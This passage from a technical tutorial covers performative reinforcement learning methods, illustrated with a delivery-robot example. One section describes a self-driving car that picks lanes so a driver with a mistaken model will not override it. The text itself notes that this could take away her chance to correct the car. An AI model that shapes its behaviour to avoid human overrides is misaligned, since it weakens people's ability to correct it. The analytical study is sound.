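To compute the extra parts of the gradient, the designer must know how people respond to a small change in the policy. The company could fit a curve to the resident's forecasts under past versions of the program. Or it could try slightly different policies and compare their returns, as *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) does for prediction models with finite differences.

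Suppose the robot drives carefully half the time. The company tries 60% and 40%, lets the resident adapt to each, and gets returns of 8 and 7. The slope is (8 − 7) / 0.2 = 5, so careful driving should increase. If the company measures before she has adapted, q is still 0.5 and the returns are 7 and 8. The slope is then −5, and the company concludes that careful driving should decrease.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, turn such comparisons into an algorithm with a guarantee. Each round has four steps:

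1. Pick a random direction u in which to change the policy's action probabilities, keeping their sum at 1 in each state.
2. Measure the returns of the policies π + δu and π − δu, each in the environment that has adapted to it.
3. Repeat for many directions and combine the differences into an estimate of the gradient.
4. In each state, move the policy a small step towards the action with the highest estimated gradient, keeping a minimum probability for every other action.

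The objective includes a bonus for random actions, equal to λ times the policy's discounted entropy. Any policy that no small change can improve is optimal for this objective if three conditions hold. Rewards and transitions must respond smoothly to the policy, without sudden changes in slope. Every policy must visit every state often enough. Lastly, λ must be large compared with the strength of the response.

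In the parcel example, coming in the morning with probability p gives a utility of 8 − 10p + 12p², which falls until p is about 0.42 and then rises. A gradient method that starts below this point converges to p = 0, where the company always comes in the afternoon and the utility is 8 instead of the 10 available at p = 1. With a bonus of λ = 6, the objective has a single peak, so the starting point no longer matters. But the peak is at p = 0.85, where the utility without the bonus is only 8.17. The company can then lower λ gradually, which leads to p = 1 here, although the guarantee no longer applies once λ is too small.

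To get within ε of the optimum, the algorithm needs a number of policy evaluations proportional to 1/ε⁴, apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving ε therefore takes about 16 times as many evaluations. Each evaluation must also be accurate to about ε², so if the company averages separate runs, halving ε also means about 16 times as many runs per evaluation. This is feasible in a simulator that includes people's reactions, but not if each evaluation means waiting weeks for a town to adapt. In Chen and Huang's simulations, the algorithm found better policies than repeated retraining did, both with and without the bonus.

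### Utilities that depend on the occupancy measure

Sometimes the forecast depends only on how often the robot takes each action. If it affects rewards but not transitions, the expected return is a function f(d) of the occupancy measure, though usually not a linear one. Reinforcement learning with general utilities deals with such functions. A standard method has three steps:

1. Calculate how much f would change with a little more of each action in each state.
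2. Use these numbers as the rewards of an ordinary MDP and solve it.
3. Move the occupancy measure a small step towards the solution, and repeat.

In the example where residents object to an uneven split between two streets, f = p − 100(p − ½)², where p is the probability of choosing the first street. The temporary reward is 1 − 200(p − ½) for the first street and 0 for the second. At p = 0.6, the reward for the first street is −19, so the robot shifts towards the second. The two rewards are equal at p = 0.505, which is the optimal policy, but a value-based learner cannot settle on it.

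This method finds the best policy when f has a single peak and curves downwards, as it does here. For the parcel, f curves upwards, so the method can stop at the afternoon policy instead of the best one. The method also fails if the forecast changes transitions, because each step then changes which occupancy measures are possible. If the resident reads the program's rule for a street the robot never visits, her forecast isn't a function of d.

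*Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) connects general utilities with performative reinforcement learning. Active inference is a theory, originally from neuroscience, in which an agent acts to make its observations match its preferences and to reduce its uncertainty. The paper treats the agent's planning as an MDP with a general utility when the agent's model of the world is fixed. When the agent updates its model with data from its own behaviour, the rewards and transitions it plans with depend on its policy. The paper assumes, as Mandal and colleagues do, that these rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy, and it leaves convergence to later work.

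### Steering a user who has the wrong model

So far the resident has been right about the robot, but a user may predict a system's actions correctly and still be wrong about their effects. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues) studies a system and a person who want the same outcomes but disagree about the transition probabilities. The system has the correct model and commits to a policy. The person then chooses her best response according to her own model.

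For example, a driver can override a self-driving car, but she overestimates the risk of accidents in faster lanes. With invented numbers:

| Lane | True value | The driver's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 4 |
| Middle | 7 | 3 |
| Fast | 10 | −2 |

Moving the car to the slow lane costs her 2 in effort, so an override is worth 2. If the car takes the fast lane, she overrides it. If it takes the middle lane, she leaves it alone and they get 7. If she must decide before seeing which lane the car picks, the car can do slightly better by choosing the fast lane just under 20% of the time. Her estimate of the average is still above 2, so she doesn't override, and the true average is almost 7.6.

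Bellman's equation fails in this setting because what the car has committed to do later affects whether the person overrides it now. The best policy may also have to depend on which states the car has already visited. Finding the best commitment is NP-hard, so Dimitrakakis and colleagues use an approximate method that works backwards from the end of the run. In each state, it solves a linear program for each action the person might take, to find the car's best policy among those that make her prefer that action.

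They tested this in simulations of a highway and of an agent that gathers food and maintains a shelter. Systems that knew the person's model did considerably better than one that assumed her model was correct. When the penalty for overriding was small, the system with the wrong assumption did worse than one that followed her mistaken plan, because she kept overriding it and incurring the penalty.

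These results assume that the system knows exactly what the person believes and is itself right about the world. If the car were wrong about the fast lane, a policy designed to avoid overrides would remove the driver's chance to correct it. Dimitrakakis and colleagues also assume that the system can commit to a policy, and leave the case where it cannot for later work.

### Judging policies by their worst case

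The company may not know how the resident makes her forecast. Suppose she either reads the program, so that q = p, or has a fixed forecast of 0.6. Driving carefully with probability p is worth 5 + 5p in the first case and 11 − 5p in the second. If the company thinks the cases equally likely, every policy averages 8. But only p = 0.6 guarantees 8. Always driving carefully could be worth only 6, and always driving fast could be worth only 5.

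When infra-Bayesian agents have no basis for assigning probabilities, they keep a set of possible hypotheses, calculate each policy's expected utility under each one, and choose the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility. They can still use ordinary probabilities for the rest of their uncertainty.

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on Newcomb's problem with $10 and $1 in the boxes and predictors of different accuracy. The agent took one box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate and both boxes when the predictor was less accurate, which is optimal. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Any program that compares whole policies would do the same, and the test provides little evidence about worst-case reasoning.

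Another experiment did test that by having the agent choose between two arms that paid 1 with probability 0.3 or 0.7. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The table gives each agent's median regret, which is how much less it was expected to earn than the best policy for its world.

| Share of risky worlds | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian agent that expects 1% risky worlds |
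|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 |

A Bayesian agent that correctly expected 99% of worlds to be risky also had a median regret of 9.6. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore does better than a Bayesian agent whose estimate of the risk is badly wrong, but worse than one whose estimate is right when the danger is rare. Worst-case evaluation makes most sense for the delivery company when the company has little evidence about the forecast rule and a wrong guess would be very expensive.

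### A procedure for choosing

1. Compare slightly different policies in similar towns once people have adapted. If the response is too weak to change which policy is best, use an ordinary MDP.
2. If past behaviour explains people's forecasts, add the forecast to the state.
3. List what could bind the robot and how people could verify it. If nothing can, retrain from several starting policies and keep the best stable result, or add a payment that makes a better policy stable.
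4. If the robot can commit and there are only a few sensible policies, try each one. Otherwise choose a method from the table.

| Method | When to use it | Data needed | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining | Nothing binds the robot, and people respond smoothly | Rewards and transitions after each release | The policy keeps changing, or it settles below the return of an earlier release |
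| Gradient with a model of the response | The robot can commit, and the company can model people's reactions | Forecasts or reactions under several past policies | Predicted gains disappear once people adapt |
| Gradient from nearby policies | The robot can commit, but the company has no model of the response | Returns of many similar policies, each after people adapt | The estimated slope changes sign when the company waits longer |
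| General utilities | The forecast depends on how often the robot takes each action and affects only rewards | Occupancy measures and a formula for utility | Policies with the same occupancy measure earn different returns |
| Commitment to steer a user | The system can commit, and the user has a known wrong model | The user's beliefs and her cost of overriding | She overrides when the model predicts she won't |
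| Worst-case evaluation | Several forecast rules are possible, with no basis for probabilities | A list of possible rules and the utility of each policy under them | The average return falls below the guaranteed level |

At the gate, the company can fit a speed limiter, show it to the resident, and compare a few weeks each of careful and fast driving, so it doesn't need any of these algorithms.
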